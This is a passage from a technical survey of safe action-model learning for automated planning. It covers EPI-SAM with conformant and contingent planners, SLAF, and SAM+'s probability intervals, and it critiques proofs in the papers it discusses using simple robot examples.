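The search can also end without a contradiction. Every remaining action is then one after which the records always show the same value of ℓ, or never show it. A model in which each of these actions simply sets ℓ to the value seen after it fits all the records and has ℓ as a precondition of a, so a safe learner must keep that precondition. For this reason EPI-SAM never has to search through combinations of effects. Each test takes at most |A| rounds, and there are 2·|A|·|F| tests, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. (Le and colleagues put the running time at the product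 of |A|, |F| and the number of transitions. That is slightly optimistic, because the clauses for a masked stretch of k steps have about k²/2 entries.)

The method can work on one fluent at a time only because an action's effects do not depend on the state. Suppose unlock opened the door only when the light was on. A door that stayed closed would then be evidence that the light was off, so an assumption about one fluent could lead to a contradiction in another, and the tests would no longer be independent. EPI-SAM excludes such state-dependent effects, but *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) presents a safe learner for them, called Conditional-SAM.

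### Plans that work whatever the effects are

EPI-SAM handles its remaining uncertainty with a conformant planner, which looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state without any observations along the way. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) gives the example of a robot that has to move an object to a third location without knowing which of two locations the object is in. The robot tries to pick up the object at the first location and drop it at the third, then does the same from the second. One of the two trips moves nothing, but the object always ends up at the third location.

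To use such a planner, EPI-SAM turns uncertainty about effects into uncertainty about the starting state. It adds a hidden fluent for every variable IsEff(ℓ, a), and these fluents never change. The clauses determine which combinations of hidden values are possible at the start. Each action a keeps its learned preconditions and gets a conditional effect for every literal ℓ, which makes ℓ true if the hidden fluent for IsEff(ℓ, a) is true. These state-dependent effects cause no problem because they occur only in the planner's input, not in the records. The real effects correspond to one of the possible starting states, so a plan that works from all of these states also works in reality. This makes EPI-SAM safe.

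Suppose the robot is back at the closed door, with the key in its hand and the light off, and the goal is door-open. Unlock followed by switch-on leaves the door open in all four combinations in the table. Switch-on followed by unlock fails if unlock closes doors.

A safe plan also needs a guarantee that the robot can use switch-on after unlock, when the door might be open or closed. The one record of the two actions does not provide this, because switch-on might require an open door that unlock had just opened, or it might require a closed door and open it itself. But suppose two more records show the robot using switch-on, once with the door visibly open beforehand and once with it visibly closed, and the door is masked afterwards both times. EPI-SAM can then delete both door literals from the preconditions of switch-on, and the planner returns the plan unlock, switch-on. This plan is safe,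 although the records do not determine which of the two actions opens the door.

### When the agent can look while acting

A robot that can see the door while acting can use a contingent plan, which branches on what it observes. Le and colleagues note that their construction works almost unchanged for contingent planners, and that these plans can be more efficient than fixed sequences of actions.

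Branching also lets the robot solve more problems. Suppose there are only two records: the record of the two actions and the one in which the robot used switch-on with the door closed. Given these records, switch-on may require a closed door. A conformant planner cannot put switch-on after unlock, because unlock might have opened the door, and no other fixed sequence is certain to work. In the contingent plan, the robot uses unlock and then looks at the door. If the door is open, the robot stops. If it is still closed, unlock does not open doors, so switch-on does, by the first of the three clauses, and the robot uses switch-on.

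### Could a safe learner solve more problems?

A simple example shows that a safe algorithm can sometimes solve a problem that EPI-SAM cannot. This contradicts Le and colleagues' statement that EPI-SAM is the strongest safe learner.

Suppose the only record is the original one, in which the robot used unlock and then switch-on, with the door masked in between. The new problem has the same starting state and the goal door-open. Repeating the recorded plan is certain to succeed, because actions are deterministic and the plan worked from this state. But EPI-SAM finds no plan. Because the door was masked just before the only use of switch-on, EPI-SAM can't rule out either door-open or ¬door-open as a precondition, so it never permits switch-on.

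The proof compares EPI-SAM only with models that give each action a single fixed list of preconditions. It establishes the weaker but useful result that every precondition EPI-SAM keeps is a real precondition in some such model that fits the records, so no safe model of this type can drop it. However, repeating the recorded plan only requires permission to use switch-on after unlock and from this particular start, not in general.

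EPI-SAM misses this plan because it learns preconditions and effects separately. If switch-on requires an open door, unlock must have opened the door in the record. If switch-on requires a closed door, unlock must have left it closed, so the plan works again in both cases. EPI-SAM in effect allows for the possibility that switch-on requires an open door and unlock does not open it, although no model that fits the record has this combination.

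### An exact formula for all consistent models

SLAF (Simultaneous Learning and Filtering) preserves the link between preconditions and effects. Amir and Chang (2014) developed it in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models*. It tracks every action model that could have produced a sequence of partial observations, along with the state the world would now be in under each model. In their introductory example, an agent has three keys and a locked door and does not know which key fits, so it starts with three possible models. If it tries the first key and sees the door unlocked, only one model remains.

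For this kind of action, SLAF uses five variables for each action and fluent. For unlock and the door, they represent whether unlock opens the door, closes it, leaves it unchanged, requires it to be open, or requires it to be closed. For each fluent, the algorithm keeps track of the possible explanations for why it is true now, those for why it is false, and what it has learned about the actions regardless of the fluent's current value. It updates all three after every action, then uses any new observation to discard explanations that no longer fit.

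Applied to the record of unlock and switch-on, these updates produce the following formula about the door:

- Unlock does not require an open door.
- If switch-on requires an open door, unlock opens the door.
- If switch-on requires a closed door, unlock does not open the door.
- Either switch-on opens the door, or unlock opens it and switch-on leaves it unchanged.

Each action has three possible effects on the door and three possible requirements (open, closed or neither), so there are 81 combinations for the two actions. The formula allows 16 of them, and in all 16, unlock followed by switch-on is possible from a closed door and leaves it open. A conformant planner using this formula would therefore accept the recorded plan that EPI-SAM rejects. No safe learner could solve more problems than such a planner, because any plan the planner rejected would fail in at least one model that fits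 the records.

If each fluent is visible at least once every k steps, for some fixed k, SLAF's formula has a size of at most about n·|A|^k for n fluents, however long the records are. The running time for T recorded steps then grows as T·n, compared with T²·n in general. In tests on four competition domains with 19 to 250 fluents, Amir and Chang's program received ten randomly chosen fluents per step and took about a millisecond per step for 200 fluents.

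Amir and Chang did not use the formula for safe planning, however. They extracted a single consistent model from it, planned with that model, and learned from the result if the plan failed. Extraction was also slower than learning, taking 42.3 seconds compared with 2.2 in a block-stacking domain with 209 fluents and 1,000 actions. Since the test records contained no failed actions, the extraction program tended to return a model without any preconditions. Amir and Chang added a rule of thumb that an action that makes a fluent true requires it to be false beforehand, but the learned preconditions were still often wrong. If failures are acceptable, an agent can correct such errors as it goes, and Amir and Chang cite a guarantee that it will reach its goal in bounded time. Safe planning does not allow failures, so it requires a plan that works in every remaining model.

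The more recent *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) gives conditions under which a learner can recover an equivalent domain from partial information about both actions and states. EPI-SAM can produce safe plans well before the records are good enough to identify the whole model, as the plan with two candidate door-openers shows.

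### What EPI-SAM gains in data

EPI-SAM makes every inference that PI-SAM makes, so any plan that PI-SAM's model permits is also a solution to EPI-SAM's planning problem. PI-SAM's data bound under bounded concealment therefore also holds for EPI-SAM, and Le and colleagues do not prove a better one.

EPI-SAM has an advantage over PI-SAM when bounded concealment fails. For example, when sensors take a reading only at every second state, PI-SAM permits nothing. EPI-SAM can still learn from the records if the readings sometimes fall before an action and sometimes after it, as in the three records of the light.

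EPI-SAM can also handle some actions that hide their own effects. An example is again the robot described by Kikaj and colleagues, whose gripper leaves the camera's view whenever it picks up a block. If the robot backs away after each pick-up, the gripper comes back into view. The records then show the gripper empty before the pick-up, masked after it and holding the block after the retreat, so either the pick-up or the retreat must have put the block in the gripper. If another record shows an empty gripper just after a retreat, then retreating does not put a block there, and EPI-SAM concludes that picking up does.

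EPI-SAM cannot resolve some gaps either. A fluent that is never visible still blocks every action. EPI-SAM also does not help the robot whose camera fails in the dark. Its records never show the light off, so they are consistent with a building in which the light is always on. The learner therefore cannot rule out light-on as a precondition of unlock. Le and colleagues give no bound on how many records EPI-SAM needs when gaps violate bounded concealment.

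### What it costs in planning

Ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Conformant planning is much harder in general. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved it EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. When the current state is unknown, a planner has to track the set of states it might be in, and n fluents give 2ⁿ states but 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, showed that the problem is just as hard when all actions are deterministic and only the starting state is uncertain, as in the problems EPI-SAM outputs. Rintanen also proved that contingent planning with partial observations is 2-EXP-complete, so it can take doubly exponential time.

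These results are for conformant and contingent problems in general, and the conformant problems that EPI-SAM creates are easier. Haslum and Jonsson identify restricted cases that need only polynomial memory, partly because the combined effect of a long sequence of actions has a short description. The same is true here, because the door's state after any sequence depends only on the last action that affected the door. The planner therefore needs to store only the order in which it last used each action. For 10 actions there are fewer than 10 million such orders, and a plan that returns to an earlier order can leave out the steps in between. So every solvable problem with 10 actions has a plan of fewer than 10 million steps.

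The planner can also check quickly whether a literal is certain to hold after a sequence of actions. It adds an imaginary record that starts in the known state, runs the sequence and ends with the literal false, then searches for a contradiction as in the precondition test. If it finds one, the literal is certain to hold. These two shortcuts put EPI-SAM's conformant problems in PSPACE, the same class as ordinary planning.

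A general-purpose conformant planner may not exploit this structure. The simplest method of Palacios and Geffner translates a conformant problem into an ordinary one by tracking every possible starting state separately. In their tests, it exceeded a memory limit of 2.1 gigabytes on two problems with about 2,000 starting states. EPI-SAM can easily produce that many, since seven unknown effects with three possibilities each give 2,187. The size of their more compact translation is exponential only in conformant width, which is roughly the number of uncertain facts relevant to the same literal. A hidden fluent about the door affects only the door, so the width of EPI-SAM's problems depends on how many actions have unresolved effects on a single fluent, not on the total number of unknowns. More records reduce that number and therefore the computation needed for planning.

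Conformant planning is used in robotics despite its worst case. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot system that plans this way and replans when an action fails or an observation contradicts the set of states it had considered possible. Replanning helps only where the robot can survive a failed action.

It is unclear how much EPI-SAM gains in practice, because Le and colleagues tested only the simplified EPI-SAM\*. This version adds an effect to its model only if the clauses force it, and outputs an ordinary action model. From the record of unlock and switch-on, it could not conclude which action opens the door, and it would lose the information that at least one of them does. Le and colleagues argue that its precision and recall are a lower bound for the full algorithm, because EPI-SAM can make all the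 same inferences. But those figures concern single transitions, whereas the full algorithm's main advantage is in plans whose individual steps have uncertain results. Le and colleagues do not report how many more problems EPI-SAM solves or how long a conformant planner takes to solve them.

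## Actions with random effects on independent facts: SAM+

PI-SAM and EPI-SAM can handle gaps in the records, but both assume that an action always has the same effects. Suppose the records are complete but the lock sometimes jams, so unlock opens the door only 80% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) extends SAM to such actions with an algorithm called SAM+. The preconditions SAM+ learns still guarantee that an action is applicable, but it can only estimate how likely each result is, and there is a small chance that an estimate is wrong.

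### Which of SAM's rules still hold

Rule 1 still holds. If the robot used unlock in the dark, light-on is not a precondition, whether or not the door opened. Rule 3 also holds, because only an action can make a false literal true.

Rule 2 says that a literal that is false after an action is not one of its effects. This fails when effects are random, because a door may still be closed after unlock just because the lock jammed. SAM's safety proof needs this rule. If an effect always occurs, one record in which the literal was false beforehand is enough to reveal it. An effect that occurs one time in a thousand will probably not show up in 100 records, and no finite number of records can rule it out. A learner that required certainty could therefore never permit an action that might change something.

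Rule 1 needs records that contain only uses of applicable actions, and random effects make this harder to ensure. With a reliable lock, an attempt to unlock the door without the key is easy to recognise because nothing happens, but with a lock that sometimes jams, the same attempt looks like a jam. If the records list it as a use of unlock, rule 1 deletes the real precondition holding-key. *PPDDL1.0*, by Younes and Littman, defines the planning language that SAM+ uses and treats taking an inapplicable action as an error, not as an action without effect.

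### Policies and independent effects

A fixed sequence of actions works poorly when a lock can jam. The robot does better if it checks the door after each attempt and tries again if necessary. A policy describes this behaviour by assigning an action to every state. Policies could also depend on earlier history or choose actions at random, but Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that those that do neither are the easiest to implement.

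The same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. A policy's goal-achievement probability is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that reach the goal. If each attempt at the door succeeds with probability 0.8, a robot that gives up after two failed attempts succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

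PPDDL, the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard format for such problems. Younes and Littman wrote it for the first probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition, in which a server sent the planner the current state and the planner returned an action. An effect such as (probabilistic 0.8 (door-open)) opens the door with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. By default, the planner's objective in PPDDL is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

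SAM+ learns only part of this language. It assumes that an action affects each fluent independently of the others. Let p(ℓ) be the probability that the action makes the literal ℓ true if ℓ was false before. The probability that exactly the literals in a set E′ become true, out of a set E of possible effects, is then

∏ p(ℓ) for ℓ in E′ × ∏ (1 − p(ℓ)) for ℓ in E but not in E′

For example, if unlock opens the door with probability 0.8 and independently makes the robot drop the key with probability 0.1, both happen with probability 0.08 and neither with probability 0.18.

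Without the independence assumption, a learner would need a separate distribution over next states for every action in every state, or |A| · 2^|F| · (2^|F| − 1) probabilities in total. For a robot with four fluents and two actions, unlock and switch-on, that is 480. Under independence, the learner needs only 2·|F|·|A| = 16, one for each pair of literal and action. With 10 actions and 50 fluents, the totals are about 10³¹ without independence and 1,000 with it.

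However, many real effects occur together, so *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) replaces the independence assumption. Juba and Stern suggest treating a small group of dependent fluents as one fluent with several values.

### From counts to probability intervals

SAM+ gives each action the same preconditions as SAM, which are all the literals that were true before every recorded use. For each literal ℓ, it also computes an interval for the probability that the action makes ℓ true. Only uses where ℓ was false beforehand are informative, because if ℓ was already true, one cannot tell from the record whether the action would have made it true. Let n be the number of informative uses and k the number of those in which ℓ became true. The risk that a single interval misses the true probability is δ′.

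| What the records show | Probability interval for ℓ |
|---|---|
| ℓ became true every time (k = n) | from 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1 |
| ℓ became true some of the time | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) |
| ℓ never became true (k = 0) | from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n |

SAM+ clips each interval to [0, 1]. If n is 0, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which does no harm because ℓ is then still a precondition.

SAM+ divides δ equally among the intervals so that they are all correct together with probability at least 1−δ. Each interval therefore gets δ′ = δ/(2·|F|·|A|). With four fluents, two actions and δ = 0.05, δ′ is 0.05/16, or about 0.003.

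If unlock opened the door in 80 of 100 uses, the interval is about [0.62, 0.98]. With 800 successes in 1,000 uses, it narrows to about [0.74, 0.86]. Ten times as much data only reduces the interval to about a third of its width, because the width is proportional to 1/√n.

The other two intervals shrink in proportion to 1/n. If unlock had opened the door in all 100 uses, the lower limit would be about 0.94, compared with 0.82 from the formula for mixed results. If the robot never dropped the key in 100 uses, the upper limit on the probability that it drops the key next time is still 0.058.

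The printed condition for the first row of the table seems wrong. It requires that ℓ was true after every use in which ℓ was true before (ℓ ∈ s). The jamming lock would satisfy this condition because the robot never unlocks an open door, so there are no such uses to check. The interval for 80 successes in 100 would then be [0.94, 1], which excludes the true value of 0.8. The proof counts uses in which ℓ was false before, so the condition should say ℓ ∉ s, as in the table.

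Juba and Stern separately published a worked example, but it leaves out this case, so it cannot settle the matter. The printed condition would fail there too, because it would put the probability of a robot getting wet above 0.99, although the robot gets wet in a third of its 300 trips.

### Planning for the worst case

Juba and Stern call their output format PPDDL with Imprecise Probabilities, or PPDDL-IP. It has the same preconditions as ordinary PPDDL but replaces each probability with an interval. A PPDDL-IP model represents every PPDDL model whose probabilities lie within its intervals.

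The format builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), a much older kind of planning problem in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (Delgado, Sanner and colleagues, 2020) describes versions in which the probabilities are only partly known. In its example, the designer of a traffic light cannot say exactly how many drivers will turn. Planning then resembles a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent called Nature chooses the worst probabilities for the agent within the permitted limits.

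For the goal-achievement probability, the value V(s) of a state is 1 if the goal holds in s. In every other state it satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a, min over permitted probabilities P, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

This quantity is the maximin success probability, and a policy that attains it succeeds with at least that probability in every model within the intervals. The worst case may use a different probability each time the robot uses unlock, although the real lock's probability never changes. This can only lower the guaranteed value, so the guarantee still holds.

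The table applies this to the robot at the closed door with the key in its hand. In the learned model, every attempt might also make the robot drop the key or move away from the door. If it did, the robot could not try again, because it has only two actions.

| Policy | True success probability | Guaranteed after 100 uses | Guaranteed after 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
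| Up to two attempts | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Retry while possible | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.996 |

Juba and Stern's proofs use a simpler and lower bound, which multiplies the lowest permitted probabilities along each trajectory and adds the products for all trajectories that reach the goal. For one attempt after 100 uses, half of them with the light on, this bound is only 0.49. Runs in which the door opens and the robot also drops the key add nothing to it, because the lowest permitted probability of dropping the key is zero.

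The exact worst case is harder to compute because the probabilities of different fluents multiply. Delgado and colleagues had to solve many nonlinear optimisation problems. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) prove that a worst case can always be found at the extreme points of each factor's permitted range. For a true-or-false fluent, these are the two ends of its interval. Checking every combination can still take a long time, so they also give an approximation that errs only on the safe side.

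In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with 11,153 states, the full check took 2,536 seconds and guaranteed a value of 0.73. The approximation gave the same value in 44 seconds. Multiplying the ends of the intervals took 6 seconds but guaranteed only 0.65. Schnitzer and colleagues built these methods into PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems.

### Safety with high probability

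Juba and Stern's safety theorem has two parts. First, as with SAM, every action the learned model permits is certain to be applicable. Second, with probability at least 1−δ over the training data, every interval contains the true probability.

The proof of the second part starts with a single interval. By a standard inequality, the observed success rate in n trials differs from the true probability by more than γ with probability at most 2e^(−2γ²n). Setting this bound equal to δ′ and solving for γ gives the margin √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)). If a literal's probability of becoming true is at least x, the chance that it never becomes true in n trials is at most (1−x)^n ≤ e^(−xn). The last expression equals δ′ when x = ln(1/δ′)/n, which gives the bound for a literal that never became true. The same argument, applied to the probability that the literal does not become true, covers the case in which it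 became true every time.

The last step uses the union bound, by which the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances. The robot has 16 intervals, each wrong with probability at most 0.05/16, so the chance that any is wrong is at most 0.05.

With SAM+, δ is the risk of solving too few problems, as it was with SAM, and also the risk that the guarantee is wrong. Even if all the intervals are correct, a guaranteed success probability of 0.83 still allows the robot to fail in up to 17% of runs.

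The guarantee also depends on how people select the records. SAM stays safe with any selection of correct records, but SAM+ does not. Suppose an operator deletes the 20 runs in which the lock jammed. The remaining 80 records all show the door opening, and SAM+ infers that unlock works at least 93% of the time. A planner might then plan only one attempt for a task that requires 90% reliability.

The proof also has a small gap. The inequality for mixed results requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance, but a robot that retries after a jam uses unlock more often when it is unlucky. Juba and Stern use a version for sequences of dependent trials (the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality), which still requires a fixed number. Dividing δ′ by T gives a strict guarantee for every possible number of uses up to a limit T. For T = 1,000, the interval for 800 successes in 1,000 widens from about [0.74,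 0.86] to [0.72, 0.88]. The formulas for literals that always or never became true do not need this correction.

### How many trajectories guarantee a useful model

The completeness theorem compares the learned model with the policies that produced the training data. These policies may fail on some runs, and the learner does not need to know them. Suppose they solve a random problem with probability p, taking into account both the choice of problem and the random effects, and take L steps on average. Then the following number m of trajectories is enough:

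m ≥ 4096 · |A|² · |F|³ · L² / ((1−ε)⁴ · ε⁴) · ln(4·|F|·|A|/δ)

With probability at least 1−2δ, the learned model then has an expected maximin success probability of at least p−ε. A planner that maximises this value therefore does almost as well as the demonstrators, and may do much better if some of them chose badly.

For 10 actions, 50 fluents, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁸ trajectories. A robot that recorded one every second would need about 100 billion years to collect that many. SAM's bound for the same numbers of actions and fluents was about 11,000 trajectories.

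The high powers come from four steps in the proof, each of which allows for the worst:

1. The proof ignores actions that appear in less than about a fraction ε/|A| of the trajectories, since doing without all of them costs at most about ε in success probability. An action just above that threshold appears in so few runs that collecting enough records of it multiplies the total by |A|/ε.
2. A literal may be false before only a small share of an action's uses, and only those uses are informative. The proof allows for a share as small as about ε/(|A|·|F|), which multiplies the total by |A|·|F|/ε.
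3. An interval of width w requires about 1/w² informative uses.
4. A policy of L steps relies on about L·|F| intervals, whose errors can add up. Each interval may therefore have a width of only about ε/(L·|F|), so 1/w² becomes L²·|F|²/ε².

Multiplying these factors gives |A|²·|F|³·L²/ε⁴. (One line of the published proof has |F|² where the preceding lemma gives |F|³, but the theorem itself has the right power.)

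The theorem shows that this many trajectories are enough, but nobody has proved that a learner needs close to that many, and the argument could be tightened a lot. For example, step 3 treats every effect as random. In most domains, a given action leaves most fluents unchanged, and the intervals for those fluents shrink as 1/n rather than 1/√n. If every effect looked deterministic, the same proof would need fewer than 10¹⁴ trajectories, which is still far too many to collect but more than 30,000 times fewer.

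The intervals for mixed results are also wider than necessary. Schnitzer and colleagues use exact binomial intervals. For 80 successes in 100 trials and the same δ′, the exact interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.90 instead of 0.62 to 0.98.

Their experiments give a better idea of how many trajectories are needed in practice. They learn intervals for independent parts of a system and split the permitted risk of error among those parts, much as SAM+ does. In the aircraft problem, a learner that ignored the independence needed a million trajectories to reach a certain guaranteed value, while their best method needed 60,000 at a confidence level of 99.99%. The comparison with SAM+ is loose, because their learner chose its own actions while collecting data and did not have to learn preconditions. SAM+ is meant to avoid trying actions in order to learn about them, since an untested action could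 be dangerous.

### Using an ordinary probabilistic planner

Most PPDDL planners expect single probabilities, so Juba and Stern also convert the learned model into ordinary PPDDL. They use the observed success rate k/n for literals that became true only some of the time, and the midpoint of the interval for those that always or never became true.

A single number hides how uncertain it is, so the converted model needs stricter preconditions. If an interval is too wide, the literal becomes a precondition, and the model permits the action only where the literal is already true and its probability does not matter. The required number of informative uses depends on L′, the maximum length of a run:

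- If the literal became true some of the time: 8·|F|²·L′² / ((1−ε)⁴·ε²) · ln(4·|F|·|A|/δ)
- If it became true always or never: 2·|F|·L′ / (ε·(1−ε)²) · ln(2·|F|·|A|/δ)

For the robot with four fluents and two actions, runs of up to five steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a literal that looks deterministic needs about 2,850 uses of the action, and the state of the door after unlock needs about 3.2 million. Until then, the converted model never permits unlock, because it requires both door-open and ¬door-open as preconditions. The model with intervals can guarantee a success probability of 0.83 after 100 uses.

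According to Juba and Stern's theorem, the converted model overstates a policy's success probability by a factor of at most 1+ε, with probability at least 1−δ. This cannot be right for very small probabilities. If unlock never affects the light, the midpoint of the interval still gives it a small chance of switching the light on, so the converted model assigns a positive success probability to a policy that can never succeed. The true probability is zero, and multiplying it by 1+ε still gives zero.

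The proof assumes that a small absolute error in a probability is also a small relative error, which is false when the true probability is close to zero. The absolute error is still bounded. In each step, the estimated probabilities are off by at most w/2 for each fluent, where w is now the largest permitted width, and over L′ steps these errors add up to less than ε. An estimate of 0.9 is therefore accurate to within ε, but a policy with an estimate below ε may never work.

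The completeness theorem for the converted model needs only the absolute bound. It guarantees a success probability of at least p − 3ε for the best policy of length up to L/ε. One ε covers training runs longer than L/ε, which make up at most a fraction ε of all runs because the average length is L. The other two cover overestimates and underestimates.

Juba and Stern state the same number of trajectories for this theorem as for the model with intervals. But they also set L′ to L/ε, and the number of informative uses required for a random effect grows with L′², so the proof needs another factor of 1/ε². In the example with 10 actions and 50 fluents, this raises the total from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰.

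### The coffee robot

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) illustrates the algorithm with a robot that fetches coffee on a rainy day. The example has five fluents: in-office, has-umbrella, is-wet, has-coffee and user-has-coffee. The robot starts dry in the office without an umbrella, and the goal is that the user has coffee and the robot is still dry. Leaving the office or returning to it without an umbrella makes the robot wet with probability 0.9. The other actions have deterministic effects.

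The records contain four different trajectories. In the first, the robot leaves without an umbrella and gets wet at once. In the second, it gets wet on the way back. In the third, it happens to stay dry both times and delivers the coffee. In the fourth, it takes an umbrella and succeeds.

Leaving without an umbrella requires only that the robot is in the office and has no umbrella. But SAM+ learns five preconditions, because every time the robot left this way, it was also dry and neither it nor the user had coffee.

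If each trajectory appears once in the records, the robot got wet on one of three departures without an umbrella. With δ′ = 0.1, the interval is 1/3 ± 0.71, which covers every possible probability. If each trajectory appears 100 times, the margin falls to 0.07. (Juba and Stern use δ = 0.1 for each interval here without dividing it. There are 70 intervals for five fluents and seven actions, so joint confidence of 90% would require a margin of 0.11.)

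Either way, the second interval excludes the true value of 0.9, because Juba and Stern chose the numbers of trajectories by hand, whereas the safety theorem requires records of what actually happened. They then use more realistic numbers, with 895 copies of the first trajectory, 95 of the second, 10 of the third and 1,000 of the fourth. The estimated probability of getting wet on leaving is now 895 out of 1,000, close to the true value.

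In this example, a learned model can also do better than the demonstrators, who reached the goal in only 1,010 of 2,000 runs. The route with the umbrella always works in reality. With δ = 0.1 divided among the 70 intervals, each effect on this route has an interval at most 0.0066 wide. The route takes five actions, and 22 results have to turn out as expected, so the model guarantees a success probability of at least 0.86.

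Juba and Stern ran no experiments on benchmark domains. The coffee example shows how to compute the model but does not test its guarantees. Its converted PPDDL version also leaves out the stricter preconditions. With five-step runs and ε = 0.1, these preconditions would require about 4,000 uses of an action, even if its effects always looked the same. The example has at most 1,105 uses of any action, so the robot could not yet leave the office under a converted model with the full guarantee.

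## Actions whose random effects occur together

SAM+ treats an action's effects as independent, but many real actions succeed or fail as a whole. Suppose unlock works 80% of the time. When it works, the door opens and the key stays in the lock, so the robot no longer holds it. When the lock jams, nothing changes. The literals door-open and ¬holding-key therefore each become true with probability 0.8. SAM+ would estimate both probabilities correctly, but multiplying them gives the wrong probabilities for the next state.

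| State after unlock | True probability | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, key not in hand | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Door open, key in hand | 0 | 0.16 |
| Door closed, key not in hand | 0 | 0.16 |
| Door closed, key in hand | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The independent model assigns a total probability of 0.32 to states that never occur. More records do not correct this, because they only bring the two estimates closer to 0.8.

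Yet the records contain overwhelming evidence against independence. If the two effects were independent, about 32 of every 100 uses would end in one of the two impossible states, and the chance of seeing no such case in 100 uses would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. SAM+ discards this evidence because Juba and Stern count each literal separately, which takes only one pass through the records but does not show which effects occurred together. Anyone who still has the records can check whether the effects are independent before relying on the model.

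### How the error affects a plan

The impossible states start to matter when a plan has a second step. Suppose the robot may try the lock twice. A jam leaves the key in its hand, so the true success probability is 0.96. In the independent model, the robot usually loses the key even when the door stays closed. It can try again with probability only 0.04, which gives a success probability of 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.832. Unlimited attempts raise this to just 0.833, although in reality the robot would always succeed eventually. A planner using this model would prefer another door that opens 90% of the time but allows only one attempt.

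The independent model can also be too optimistic. The same key opens a cabinet behind the door, and the cabinet's lock never jams. The robot cannot pull the key out of the door. A plan to unlock the door and then the cabinet never works, because the robot has lost the key whenever the door is open. The independent model gives this plan a success probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

SAM+'s intervals do not prevent the mistake. After 800 successes in 1,000 uses, the intervals for door-open and ¬holding-key both run from about 0.74 to 0.86. For a plan that needs the door open and the key still held, the lowest success probability these intervals allow is 0.74 × (1 − 0.86), or about 0.10. SAM+ therefore guarantees a 10% chance of success for an impossible plan, and the planner will choose that plan if the only alternative has a 5% chance. This does not contradict Juba and Stern's safety theorem,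 which assumes independent effects.

A planner could keep the intervals and drop the independence assumption. If two literals become true with probabilities p and q, the probability that both do can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to the smaller of p and q. Planning for the worst case in this range is safe but can be very restrictive. Consider a master switch that turns on 20 lights 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Given only the 20 separate probabilities of 0.8, the chance that all the lights come on could be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so a cautious planner has to assume 0. The independent model gives 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. Juba and Stern's suggestion of combining dependent fluents into one does not help much, because the combined fluent would have 2²⁰ values, more than a million.

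### A few effect sets for each action

Deng and Juba replace the independence assumption with a limit on the number of different outcomes an action can have. Each action has a list of effect sets E₁, …, Eᵣ with probabilities p₁, …, pᵣ that add up to 1. Every time the agent takes the action, one of the sets occurs and all its literals become true. The number r, called the support size, has to be small, but each set can contain any number of literals.

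Unlock has two effect sets, {door-open, ¬holding-key} with probability 0.8 and the empty set with probability 0.2. The master switch also has two, although one contains 20 literals. One probability is enough to describe each action's randomness, because the two probabilities sum to 1.

The idea that an action's random effects occur together is older than safe learning. *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) observes that uncertain effects are rarely independent, since an action usually either succeeds with all its effects or fails with none, or perhaps with some less desirable ones. The paper calls this the outcome assumption, traces it to earlier work on probabilistic planning rules, and uses it to learn rules for a simulated robot that stacks blocks.

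The simulation also shows where the assumption fails. A stack of blocks can collapse into a great many different arrangements. Pasula and colleagues put such rare or complicated results into a "noise" category, whose effects the model does not describe. Their learner looks for rules that explain the records well without being too complex. Leaving out these effects is reasonable for a robot that can recover from unexpected results, but a safe planner cannot rely on predictions that omit possible outcomes.

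An action can satisfy the independence assumption without having a small support size, and vice versa. If 20 lights each flicker on independently, 20 probabilities describe the result exactly, but the action has more than a million effect sets. The master switch has only two effect sets, but no set of 20 independent probabilities describes it correctly. Some actions satisfy both conditions. Juba and Stern's coffee robot always leaves the office when it tries to, and without an umbrella it gets wet with probability 0.9, so the action has two effect sets, one with is-wet and one without.

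In a 2023 workshop version, Deng and Juba wrote that small support covers the benchmark domains used in stochastic planning. By 2026 they had narrowed this to "many benchmark domains". The narrower claim allows for exceptions, such as a computer network in which each machine can crash independently during every step. Juba's *Papers* page links to code for the 2026 version.

Two of the same researchers had already dropped the independence assumption in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (Deng, Devic and Juba, 2022) also allows the parts of a state to change together. A safe learner, however, cannot try an action to find out what it does, so it depends on the situations that happen to appear in the records.

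### Effects that leave no trace

An effect is invisible if its literal was already true before the action. SAM+ can leave those uses of the action out of its count for that literal. With effect sets, part of a set may be visible and the rest hidden, so two different sets can look the same.

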